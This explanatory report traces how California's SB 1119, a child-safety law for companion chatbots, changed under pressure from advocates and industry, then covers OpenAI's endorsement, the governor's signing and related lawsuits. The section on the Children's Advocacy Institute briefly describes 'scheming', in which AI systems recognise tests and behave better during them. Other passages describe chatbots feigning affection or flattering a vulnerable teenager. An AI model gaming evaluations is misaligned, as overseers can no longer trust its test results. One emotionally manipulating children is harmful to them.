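The companies that helped negotiate the text, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, also do not appear under their own names on the June or July lists, for or against the bill, though trade associations may have represented some of them. According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not allow users under 18. The enacted law still requires Anthropic to check ages.

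## What did the bill's critics ask for, and how did the text change?

Among SB 1119's critics, child-safety groups wanted to ban chatbots that act like a child's friend, while business groups wanted fewer audits, clearer rules and less exposure to lawsuits. Lawmakers made limited changes in April and June, then rewrote much of the bill in August. They added rules on romantic and emotional behavior but also dropped or softened several requirements that companies had opposed.

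### A machine that acts like a friend

The most forceful child-safety critic was the Children's Advocacy Institute, a legal advocacy center at the University of San Diego. In *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), an April 9 letter to the bills' three authors, the institute took the position "oppose unless amended" and gave three reasons.

The main criticism was that the bill did not stop companies from programming chatbots to show children affection. The institute compared this to a romance scam, in which a swindler fakes love to get money. The March text barred a chatbot from claiming to be sentient, conscious or human, but the institute argued that a chatbot can win a lonely child's trust without any such claim. In one of its two invented examples, the chatbot says that it isn't human, asks whether that matters, and says it is the child's friend. In the other, it says that only a law could make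 it leave and that its feelings for the child will last forever.

Research that Assembly privacy staff quoted supports part of this argument. Users often know that a companion chatbot is not a person but still find the relationship emotionally meaningful, so reminding them that it is artificial may do little to weaken the attachment. The same research also describes benefits, such as comfort during stress or loneliness, which a complete ban on simulated friendship could take away.

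The institute's second complaint was that the bill counted psychological harm as a covered harm only if it was "severe". The institute asked whether California would let toy manufacturers burn children as long as the burns were not severe. It also argued that a company that looks for every kind of harm is more likely to find the severe kinds.

The March text defined a "child safety risk" as a foreseeable risk of any harm to a child, but it required operators to assess the narrower "covered harms". Lawmakers removed this confusion in April by using the narrower meaning for both, the opposite of what the institute wanted.

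Its third request was about "scheming", which the institute described as an AI system recognizing a test and cheating on it. The institute cited research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that found this behavior in models from all the major developers. If a chatbot behaves better during tests, a company could honestly report good results and still release a harmful product. The institute admitted in a footnote that this problem casts doubt on any law based on risk assessments, and saw it as a reason to prohibit some practices outright. The final law requires operators to describe their tests but does not mention scheming.

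The institute was still listed as an opponent in mid-May, but by June 16 it was offering "support if amended". The text of SB 1119 did not change between those dates, so an amendment cannot explain the shift. The institute may have shifted because it now had a model to point to, a New York bill called S 9051.

Parent Collective also offered its support if lawmakers borrowed from the New York bill. The teachers' union CFT asked for a "clear, affirmative prohibition" on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Oakland Privacy wanted less frequent audits and protection for users of all ages. Consumer Attorneys of California and Meridian Governance also registered conditional support, but committee staff did not describe their requests.

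### The New York enforcement terms

S 9051 regulates chatbots used by minors and, according to Assembly privacy staff, builds on the language of the vetoed AB 1064. The institute and Parent Collective wanted California to copy three of S 9051's enforcement terms. Assembly Judiciary staff responded to each request in their June analysis.

The first was joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the whole award from any responsible party. This could matter if one company runs a chatbot app and another supplies its AI model. Staff replied that under a 1986 California law, this rule covers only economic damages, such as medical bills. Each defendant pays for noneconomic harm, such as suffering, according to its share of the fault, so New York's clause would not work the same way in California. Staff did not discuss whether the bill could make an exception.

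The second term would have stopped companies from using contracts to make families give up their right to sue. Staff thought this was probably unnecessary because courts generally refuse to uphold contracts that are illegal or against public policy. They still suggested that Senator Steve Padilla could add a ban if he wanted to be sure.

The third was a rebuttable presumption about causation. If a chatbot encouraged a child to do something self-destructive and the child did it, a court would assume the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Staff acknowledged that this would help injured children but worried that the courts might appear to favor one side.

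That was the weakest of the three replies, and it was about the term that would probably have helped families most. Causation is central to the Raines' dispute with OpenAI, which points to Adam's suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. A presumption of causation would have required the company to disprove that its product caused the harm, though it would not have decided such a case.

The final law contains none of the three terms. A child who sues must show harm "as a result of a violation", without the benefit of a presumption.

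### What the child-safety groups won

These groups had more success with the rules on what chatbots may do. On July 1, Assembly privacy staff suggested aligning the bill with New York's to better address requests for a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. The version they reviewed had no such ban.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, partly meets the critics' requests. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. It also adds "capable of emotion" to the list of things a chatbot must not claim to be.

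Lawmakers must have added these clauses in August, because the staff's description of the June 25 version does not mention them. The staff's suggestion is good evidence that the critics had some influence, but AI companies were also negotiating over the text that summer, so the critics may not have written the clauses.

The law restricts simulated romance and some forms of emotional dependence but not ordinary friendliness, which is less than CFT had asked for. In one of the institute's two hypothetical examples, a chatbot promises a child that its feelings will last forever. The law now covers this because the chatbot is claiming to have emotions. In the other, a chatbot says it is the child's friend and will always be there, which may encourage emotional reliance. A chatbot could still call a child a friend, ask about a bad day at school and respond kindly.

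### What business groups wanted

The main business coalition accepted much of the bill's design. In an April 14 letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and four trade associations praised the bill's authors for letting young people use AI and for relying on the existing age signal. But most of the letter was about amendments the coalition wanted.

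Two early concessions are well documented. The Chamber suggested defining harm to privacy in terms of "privacy rights protected by state or federal law", and a similar definition for discrimination. Senate privacy staff quoted the request and proposed amendments in response, and the Chamber's privacy phrase has been in the text since April 28. Staff also cited the coalition's concerns when they proposed removing the Attorney General's power to share audit reports with advocacy groups. In a June 8 letter on the twin bill, *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer Kahan) Companion Chatbots* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the coalition welcomed both changes.

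The March version required operators to reduce the risks that their assessments identified. Another April amendment extended this duty to any child safety risk. The coalition complained in June that this effectively asked companies to foresee and prevent all future harm. The final law went back to risks "identified in the risk assessment".

### Psychological harm

The Chamber's "primary remaining concern" in June was the category of severe psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child. It asked how a developer should distinguish such harm from the embarrassment, anxiety or loneliness that many children experience in everyday life. Children vary greatly in maturity, and the category covers everyone from young children to 17-year-olds. The coalition wanted lawmakers to remove the category or add objective criteria and examples.

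The coalition had a point about the vagueness, but it overstated the legal risk by implying that a single reply that met this standard would make a company liable. Assembly Judiciary staff explained that the bill used covered harms for risk assessments, while a family's lawsuit required both a violation and actual harm to the child.

The Children's Advocacy Institute had already partly answered the complaint about measurement. Its April letter quoted OpenAI as saying that it was developing ways to measure ChatGPT's emotional effects scientifically. The industry will find it harder to call such harm impossible to assess if a leading company is trying to measure it, but a measure still in development does not give a court a clear legal test.

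This category stayed in the bill through every amendment with its main wording unchanged, despite the Chamber's request to remove it and the institute's request to delete "severe".

### Audits, assessments and the cost to startups

Business groups objected to the yearly audits. The Chamber argued that audits work only when there are clear standards, and that no auditing firm has the expertise to judge a chatbot's effects on children's emotions. It also wrote that under the European Union's Digital Services Act, companies had spent millions of dollars on outside fees and found that one audit began as soon as another ended. TechNet added that lawmakers had removed an audit requirement from SB 243 the previous year after industry objections.

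CITED took the opposite view and counted independent audits among the bill's main tools for holding companies accountable. Without those audits, companies could still examine themselves, but nobody outside would check whether they had done it properly.

In June, the Chamber suggested letting the Attorney General request audit materials when investigating possible violations. It also wanted the Legislature, not the Attorney General, to define the role of audits. The final law is close to both requests. It sets out the audit rules itself, and the Attorney General needs cause to obtain a full report. Lawmakers also removed researchers' access to audit data and the requirement that the Attorney General publish a yearly report on the findings. But they did not accept the Chamber's proposal to limit mandatory audits to cases with credible evidence of serious risk or repeated violations.

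Audits will take place every two years, the interval Oakland Privacy had requested. Both the advocacy group and the companies wanted less frequent audits, so the change was not simply a victory for industry.

The California Society of Certified Public Accountants asked for a narrower change, an exemption for its members from any new rules the Attorney General wrote for auditors. It argued that they already worked under professional rules. Staff suggested aligning SB 1119 with AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, and the final text depends on that law.

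The Chamber also asked lawmakers to require new risk assessments only after a "material change" to a system, instead of every year. The final law requires an assessment before an operator releases a new chatbot or an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". This closely matches the request, though no committee analysis explains the change.

The American Innovators Network was most concerned about the cost to small companies. In a letter that Assembly Judiciary staff quoted, it argued that qualified auditors were scarce and expensive, and that "a large platform can buy its way into that market" while most startups could not. The final law temporarily exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits, which covers far more than startups. But small companies must still assess risks, follow the rules on children's chats and defend themselves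 against lawsuits.

### Sycophancy and time limits

Until August, the bill barred "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires mainly to keep the user engaged, and counted it as excessive if it was enough to impair the user's ability to decide freely. The Chamber called the term pejorative and the test subjective, and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network said the rule was too vague to follow and would invite censorship.

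Assembly privacy staff noted that the part about free choice came from California's existing legal definition of dark patterns, but they advised the author to clarify the rule. The final law refers to "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" and does not use the word "sycophantic". It has separate rules on claims of a special relationship and on emotional reliance.

The new wording is easier to understand, but it may miss some of the behavior that worried supporters. CITED's example was a chatbot that agrees with a teenager who feels worthless. Agreeing is sycophantic because it reinforces the teenager's belief, but it is hardly praise or flattery. The rule against encouraging suicidal thoughts could apply here, but a chatbot that calmly agreed with a different harmful belief might not break any of the rules.

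TechNet objected to the bill's fixed time limits, calling them a "one-size-fits-all approach". It thought operators should set limits based on their own risk assessments, whereas CITED favored strict default settings.

The limits of one hour per session and two hours per day did not change. Earlier versions blocked push notifications overnight and during school hours, and the final law is stricter, turning them off by default at all times. Lawmakers did loosen the rules on memory for older teenagers, accepting that age should matter for at least one setting.

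### Overlap with SB 243

TechNet's most detailed complaint was that companies would have to follow two chatbot laws with different rules for the same situations. SB 243 required a reminder every three hours, while SB 1119 required "periodic" ones. Both required a crisis protocol, and they used different legal terms for sexual material. TechNet also argued that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it worked.

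The Chamber made a similar argument, but its April letter wrongly stated that SB 243 would not take effect until July 1, 2027. The law was already in effect, except for its reporting requirement.

Senate Judiciary staff quoted Padilla as saying it was "vital we build upon" the existing safeguards. Waiting would also have left open SB 243's loophole on users' ages.

In July, Assembly staff suggested aligning SB 1119 and SB 243, and the final text deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. This removes the conflicts over reminders and sexual material. An operator that admits children must still meet both laws' requirements for a crisis protocol, although a single protocol could probably satisfy both. SB 243's separate right to sue also remains, so TechNet got only part of what it wanted.

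### Lawsuits and personal data

The Chamber called the bill's penalties "excessively punitive". Even if nobody had been harmed, prosecutors could seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The March version also counted every prohibited reply and every failure to comply as a separate violation, so a company that omitted several reminders in one conversation could face several penalties.

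The April amendments limited that counting rule to failures to disclose that a chatbot is AI. The final law drops the rule and does not mention punitive damages, though courts can order any other relief they consider proper. It also limits which duties families can sue over and sets thresholds for financial and emotional harm. Prosecutors can still seek penalties without proving that a child suffered harm.

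A less noticeable change may matter just as much to companies. The June version called for "measures that prevent" prohibited replies, which could suggest that any such reply broke the law. The final version calls for "reasonable measures to prevent" them. The available committee analyses do not identify who asked for the change.

The Chamber had more obvious success on personal data. Earlier versions banned operators from selling, sharing or using a child's personal information for any purpose the bill did not expressly authorize. The coalition pointed out that the bill authorized no purposes, and that the ban covered all information about a child, even information unrelated to a chatbot. The final law lists permitted uses and applies the limits only to information "gathered through the companion chatbot".

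### Four versions compared

| | March 25 | April 28 | June 25 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, according to staff's commentary | Before release and before substantial modifications |
| Risks to reduce | Those the assessment identifies | Any child safety risk | Any child safety risk | Those the assessment identifies |
| Audits | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | Every two years |
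| Audit reports | Full report to the Attorney General, who could share it with researchers and advocacy groups | Sharing with advocacy groups removed | Same as April | Summary to the Attorney General; full report only for cause |
| Sycophancy | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | Same | Same | No excessive praise or flattery |
| Emotional behavior | No claims to be sentient, conscious or human | Same | Same | Adds rules on claims of emotion, romance, special relationships and emotional reliance |
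| Past chats | Deleted within 48 hours by default | Same | Same | No general deletion rule; memory off by default |
| Notice to a linked parent | Apparently within 24 hours | Within 12 hours | Within 12 hours | As soon as practicable, or a connection to a crisis line instead |
| SB 243's duties toward known minors | Kept | Kept | Kept | Deleted |

The March figure for parental notice comes from TechNet's letter. It fits with the Senate staff's remark that the April amendments shortened the deadline.

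The bill kept its basic structure, including risk assessments, parental controls, outside audits and a right for families to sue. Most of the changes that helped companies concerned how often they must act, how much they must disclose and how easily someone can hold them liable.

The changes to crisis notices took the most away from parents. The June version required an operator to alert a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any covered harm. The final law's emergency rule covers only suicide and self-harm, and it lets the operator offer a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. It is unclear who requested this change. It may protect some children from dangerous parents, but the final law already has an exception for notices that would put a child at serious risk.

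### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to make statements, and Assembly Judiciary staff saw a possible problem in the notices that operators would have to send to children and parents. They concluded that the notices would probably survive a challenge because *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, lets the government require accurate, uncontroversial factual disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial public interest.

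This reasoning works well for a notice that a chatbot is artificial, but less well for a warning that a child is at substantial risk, because that warning is partly a judgment and could be wrong. The final law reduces that problem by giving operators an alternative to notifying parents in an emergency.

Senate Judiciary staff also reviewed the advertising rules. Commercial speech has less constitutional protection than most other speech, and staff thought children were especially vulnerable to ads inside a chat. They compared such ads to a restaurant recommendation from a best friend who turns out to have been paid to make it. Padilla agreed to narrow the ban to advertising that uses data about the child, and staff considered the result specific enough.

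In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Like SB 1119, that law requires companies to assess risks to children and use protective default settings.

The two judiciary committees described the 2026 appeals ruling differently. The Assembly's staff wrote that the trial and appeals courts both blocked the law because its requirements regulated speech based on content. The Senate's staff wrote that courts had blocked parts of it on free-speech and vagueness grounds, but that the appeals court had rejected the claim that the whole law unconstitutionally restricted content.

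If the Assembly's account is right, a court might object to SB 1119's required risk assessments themselves, whereas on the Senate's account vague wording is the greater danger. Senate staff thought the advertising rules avoided that danger because they were clear prohibitions. Lawmakers later added a rule against praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which is harder to describe as a clear prohibition.

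Assembly privacy staff also considered whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech at all. They quoted the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that AI has no First Amendment rights but that restrictions on AI can violate people's rights. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 case that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's output becomes less connected to a human's choices. On this view, a company has a weaker claim to protection for a reply that its engineers neither wrote nor predicted.

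Other scholars whom staff quoted cautioned that if people carefully shape a model to express their own views, its output may convey those people's speech. Courts would then have to decide how much human involvement is enough. A Florida judge had rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III's death, but the case later settled, and staff acknowledged that no court had authoritatively resolved the question.

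Staff also argued that the bill mostly targeted "abhorrent content" that an adult could be held legally liable for saying to a child. That is a good defense of the rules on suicide and sexual abuse, but not of the rules on flattery, since an adult who praises a child too much has broken no law. The flattery rules are probably more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than the ones on self-harm.

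### Age checks and privacy

Age checks can force people to reveal personal information before they use a service. The committees answered that SB 1119 let operators either use the existing age signal or protect every user as if they were a child. Senate Judiciary staff stressed that operators would not have to guess anyone's age. The Chamber liked this approach because companies would not have to build a second system.

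That answer is less complete for the final law. If the signal does not reveal a user's age, an operator that checks ages must use the standard in California's social media law, which could require more personal information. The staff's summary of the June version does not mention this fallback.

Lawmakers also removed a significant privacy protection, the 48-hour deletion rule. Turning memory off stops a chatbot from using old conversations in new ones, but it doesn't require the company to erase them. In some cases involving suicide or self-harm, operators must now keep conversations for at least three years. This preserves evidence a family may need, which the earlier rule could have destroyed, but it leaves companies holding more of a child's private conversations.

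Keeping audit reports secret raised a different concern, because Californians generally have a right to see public records. Senate Judiciary staff replied that state law often exempts businesses' confidential information. The reports remain confidential under the final law.

### Where the critics stood at the end

Most of these groups' positions on the August text are unclear. The last committee list dates from July 1, when the business groups still opposed the bill, most of them unless lawmakers amended it. Staff wrote in the same analysis that the child-safety critics, CFT and Oakland Privacy still offered conditional support.

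OpenAI endorsed the final bill, but that does not show that the trade associations did. The Chamber got much of what it wanted on risk assessments, audit reports and personal data, so it could have dropped its opposition, but it could also have kept opposing the bill over psychological harm and mandatory audits. The institute faced a similar choice. The final bill had new limits on romance and emotional reliance, but it did not ban simulated friendship or include any of New York's three enforcement terms.

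## Why did OpenAI and Governor Newsom back the bill, and what followed?

OpenAI announced its support for SB 1119 on Monday, August 31, 2026, shortly before the Legislature passed it. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated the previous Friday, August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "strongly supports" the bill. The bill was last amended that same day, so OpenAI had either seen the amendments coming or been satisfied with the August 17 version. Newsom signed the bill 13 days after the date on the letter.

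### What OpenAI endorsed

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, signed the letter and wrote the public announcement, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026). She argued there that teenagers should keep their access to AI but get stronger protections by default. She wrote that in any given week, almost 90% of teenage ChatGPT users use it to learn, look things up, build skills or get work done. That is a good argument against shutting them out, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them also confide in the chatbot, as Adam Raine did after first asking it for help with homework.

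O'Leary listed seven requirements that OpenAI supported: determining users' ages, addressing risks before release, independent audits, protection from harmful content, tools for parents, connections to crisis support, and limits on targeted advertising and the use of personal data. She did not mention families' right to sue or the default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. These omissions suggest that OpenAI was less eager to advertise those two provisions, but they do not prove that it objected to either, since it endorsed the whole bill.

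OpenAI most wanted to protect ChatGPT's memory. O'Leary argued that information from earlier conversations helps the chatbot apply safeguards consistently, detect worrying patterns and support long school projects. In the letter, she credited lawmakers with preserving "responsible uses of memory" for teenagers aged 13 through 17. This is only partly true of the enacted text, whose looser rule on memory covers only 16- and 17-year-olds. Operators can still keep information they need for a younger child's safety, which addresses part of her argument.

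OpenAI had also just launched ChatGPT for Teens, on August 18, which met some of the bill's requirements. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. Its rules for these users bar ChatGPT from romantic talk, from fostering emotional dependence and from presenting itself as human or sentient. Adam's Law has similar rules, so OpenAI had less to change than a company starting from scratch. It still had to prepare for outside audits and for the age signal, which the law puts ahead of a company's own estimate.

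O'Leary wrote that "continued study and collaboration" could improve key provisions once the law was in force. She didn't name the provisions, but OpenAI evidently expected to keep discussing the rules after the bill passed.

### Endorsing a law named after Adam Raine

OpenAI backed a bill named after a boy whose parents were suing the company over his death. Neither the letter nor the announcement mentions Adam or the name "Adam's Law". OpenAI did not concede any of the Raines' allegations in its endorsement, and it had denied them in court.

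OpenAI's support for the bill may have been sincere. The company had announced parental controls in September 2025 and accepted age checks and audits in its ballot measure the following January. It also asked the governor to sign Adam's Law, even though the law exposed it to large penalties and new lawsuits from families. If it had only wanted good publicity, it could have praised the bill's goals without making that request.

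Sceptics could point to an announcement that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in October 2025. Less than 24 hours after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Altman said ChatGPT would offer erotica to "verified adults", as well as personalities that could act like a friend. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025) drew attention to the announcement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan responded that AI companies "will always choose profits over children's lives". Ten months later, OpenAI praised her work on SB 1119.

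Sceptics had another reason for doubt after the final week of negotiations. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that Altman tried to speak with the governor that week. It also reported that amendments made that Friday narrowed the situations in which families could sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly, and OpenAI told Politico that Newsom had talked with a wide variety of stakeholders.

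The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI influenced the amendments, but it doesn't show which ones. Forlini reported that several other companies took part in the talks, and business groups had been asking for less exposure to lawsuits since the spring. Both readings of the endorsement may be partly right, since OpenAI could want national standards for teenagers' use of AI and want them to resemble its own product.

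OpenAI had another reason to like the bill. It had an obvious interest in keeping chatbots under separate, more permissive rules than social media. In the letter, O'Leary praised lawmakers for recognizing that "AI is not social media" and contrasted SB 1119 with legislation on addictive feeds. Newsom was about to receive a bill of that kind, AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to remove certain features for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms.

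OpenAI also supported other state bills. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists four, covering independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, biological threats, and children's use of companion chatbots. At the same time, the company asked Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI systems.

### What the other companies did

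OpenAI seems to have been the only major technology company to take a public position on SB 1119 before it passed. The evidence is thin, because the claim comes from an unidentified news report quoted by disorderly, a user of the online forum Lemmy. The claim is consistent with the committee lists from June and July, which include none of the large AI companies.

Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* proposes that federal legislation include four protections for minors: evidence-backed guidelines for how AI interacts with them, notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on "gamified rewards", and a protocol for pausing and directing users to help when they ask about self-harm. Adam's Law also covers sentience and self-harm but, unlike these four proposals, includes outside audits and lawsuits by families.

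Meta and Character.AI had barred minors from their AI chatbots by early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Google and Character.AI had settled lawsuits that January, and Kentucky's attorney general had filed the first state lawsuit against Character.AI. Companies that bar minors, as Anthropic also does, have much less at stake in Adam's Law.

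### Ten days on the governor's desk

On September 3, SB 1119 was among hundreds of measures awaiting Newsom's decision, according to the Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026). He signed it a week later, nearly three weeks before the September 30 deadline given in California Courts' September 8 news digest, *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026).

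OpenAI publicly urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1119. The best-known veto request came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and concerned AB 1709, the social media bill.

Child-safety supporters had started pressing Newsom long before the bill reached him. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Faces Pressure Campaign Over AI Chatbots’ Child Safety* (2025) reported in December 2025 that advocates and legislators were frustrated by the veto and wanted him to hear their concerns before the new session. On January 8, 2026, he called for stronger protections for children online in his State of the State address. Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed the speech and noted that it covered AI as well as social media and gaming. A second veto would have broken his October promise and the commitment he made in that speech.

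Newsom may also have had political reasons for signing. Gizmodo described him as a longtime friend of Silicon Valley who was nearing the end of his term, was widely expected to run for president in 2028, and faced a public that had soured on AI. Linking these circumstances to his motives is informed speculation, but signing carried little political risk because no senator had opposed the bill and OpenAI, which makes the best-known chatbot, wanted it to become law.

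### The signing and the 13 bills

Newsom held a press conference on September 10 to announce the 13 bills on children's online safety. He said that "parents can't compete" with the engineering and algorithms they face and, according to CalMatters, that they end up feeling like "a lousy parent". After the signing, Bauer-Kahan said that everyone raising teenagers had seen the youth mental health crisis firsthand.

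Besides Adam's Law, the package included measures that:

- restrict "addictive" social media features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, for users under 16 (AB 1709)
- make social media companies liable for damages if their platforms harm a child
- expand and revise the state's age-checking rules (AB 1856)
- give companies more responsibility for acting on child abuse content
- ban toys that contain companion chatbots for four years (SB 867).

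Earlier that week, Newsom had signed two bills setting standards for independent AI auditors. Another new law bars businesses from requiring children to hand over personal data to use their services.

In August, a few weeks before the signing, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit by a coalition of state attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, as a trial began. The states had accused Meta of knowingly harming teenagers' mental health through addictive features. Meta also agreed to limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop sending them notifications during school hours. The case concerned social media, but it made default settings for children look less like an experiment only California would try.

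Adam's Law allows a connection to a crisis line instead of an alert to parents in response to threats of self-harm. CalMatters' report on the signing incorrectly described the alerts as mandatory.

### Does the law avoid the ban Newsom objected to?

In his written statement, which MLex reproduced in part, Newsom said that "innovation comes with responsibility" and that protections must keep pace with technology. These reasons apply to all 13 bills and don't explain why he accepted SB 1119 after rejecting AB 1064, so the best way to judge his consistency is to compare the law with his veto message.

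Adam's Law avoids the ban on minors that Newsom had warned of, at least legally, because it requires companies only to take reasonable measures against harmful replies.

Lawmakers avoided a second objection to AB 1064, the vetoed bill. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that critics complained the bill would have required factually accurate replies and left companies and regulators to decide what was true. They were probably referring to its rule against putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy. Adam's Law restricts flattery and emotional manipulation but has no general rule on accuracy.

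The law's practical effect is less certain, since some companies may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to comply. Meta and Character.AI barred minors before Adam's Law existed, so the law did not cause those decisions, but it gives the companies little reason to reverse them. OpenAI, by contrast, has a new product for teenagers. Teenagers will probably still have access to a major general-purpose chatbot, though perhaps to fewer companion apps.

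Newsom had also written that teenagers need to learn how to use AI. The law allows this, but its two-hour daily limit makes no exception for homework, so a 17-year-old working on a long project would need a parent with a linked account to extend the time.

Newsom signed AB 1709 even though the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the bill's definition of "addictive features" was so broad that it would amount to a full social media ban for children under 16. He had made a similar complaint about AB 1064, so his decision to sign AB 1709 suggests that he did not oppose every law that might keep teenagers off a service. He may have considered access to AI more important for teenagers' education than access to social media, or he may have become more willing to accept strict rules in the year between the two decisions.

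### The first court challenges

On November 6, Lecher (2026) reported in *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* that Meta, TikTok and Google had sued to block AB 1709, the social media law, which takes effect in January. These suits do not challenge SB 1119.

The three companies filed separate complaints. According to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*, their main arguments are that restricting features such as personalized feeds violates the First Amendment and that Section 230 bars the law. Section 230 is a federal statute that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post.

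The First Amendment argument matters more for Adam's Law than Section 230 does. If courts treat limits on a product's features as limits on speech, a chatbot company could use the same reasoning to challenge the law's default settings for memory and notifications. Section 230 would probably help the company less, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system, not from another user.

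The 2026 appeals ruling on the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act gives California some reassurance about age checks. Judge Milan D. Smith wrote for the three-judge panel that NetChoice had not shown that the act's age-estimation requirement was likely unconstitutional on its face, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). The panel relied on the evidence it had, so a company with better evidence, or one challenging a specific method of checking ages, could still win.

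The method will depend partly on the regulations Bonta proposed in May. Law360's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which tracks a case about the state's 2024 social media law, notes that the regulations cover parental consent as well as age. Adam's Law uses only the age standard, so it will not require a parent's permission to use a chatbot.

### Other states and Congress

Wicks predicted in August that Adam's Law would become "a model for the country", and Senator Steve Padilla called it a potential "national blueprint". Many states had started writing their own rules before California finished. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who run a legislative tracker for the Future of Privacy Forum, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals during the 2026 sessions.

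Some of the resulting laws cover more products than California's. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska took the broadest approach, regulating conversational AI services open to the general public. TechNet complained that California's definition would cover ordinary productivity assistants, and that objection would apply at least as strongly in those four states.

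States also differ on when a company must treat a user as a child. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill whose disclosure duties would apply when a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. An Arizona bill would cover only minors with accounts. Some safety advocates fear that companies could ignore strong signs that an unregistered user is a child. Adam's Law largely avoids this problem by requiring operators to either determine users' ages or protect everyone. A state that copied only the law's rules on harmful replies would lose that protection.

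Congress was discussing two bipartisan Senate bills in April. Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require AI companies to create "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called it an early test of whether Congress could write rules that survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts had blocked many state laws on children's online safety.

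The other bill was the GUARD Act, led by Republican Senator Josh Hawley. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that before a committee session on the bill, families who said chatbots had harmed their children wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees to ask for strict safeguards. O'Leary described California's bill as a chance to set a standard "in the absence of federal action". If Congress passes a chatbot law, its effect on Adam's Law will depend on whether the federal law lets states keep stricter rules.
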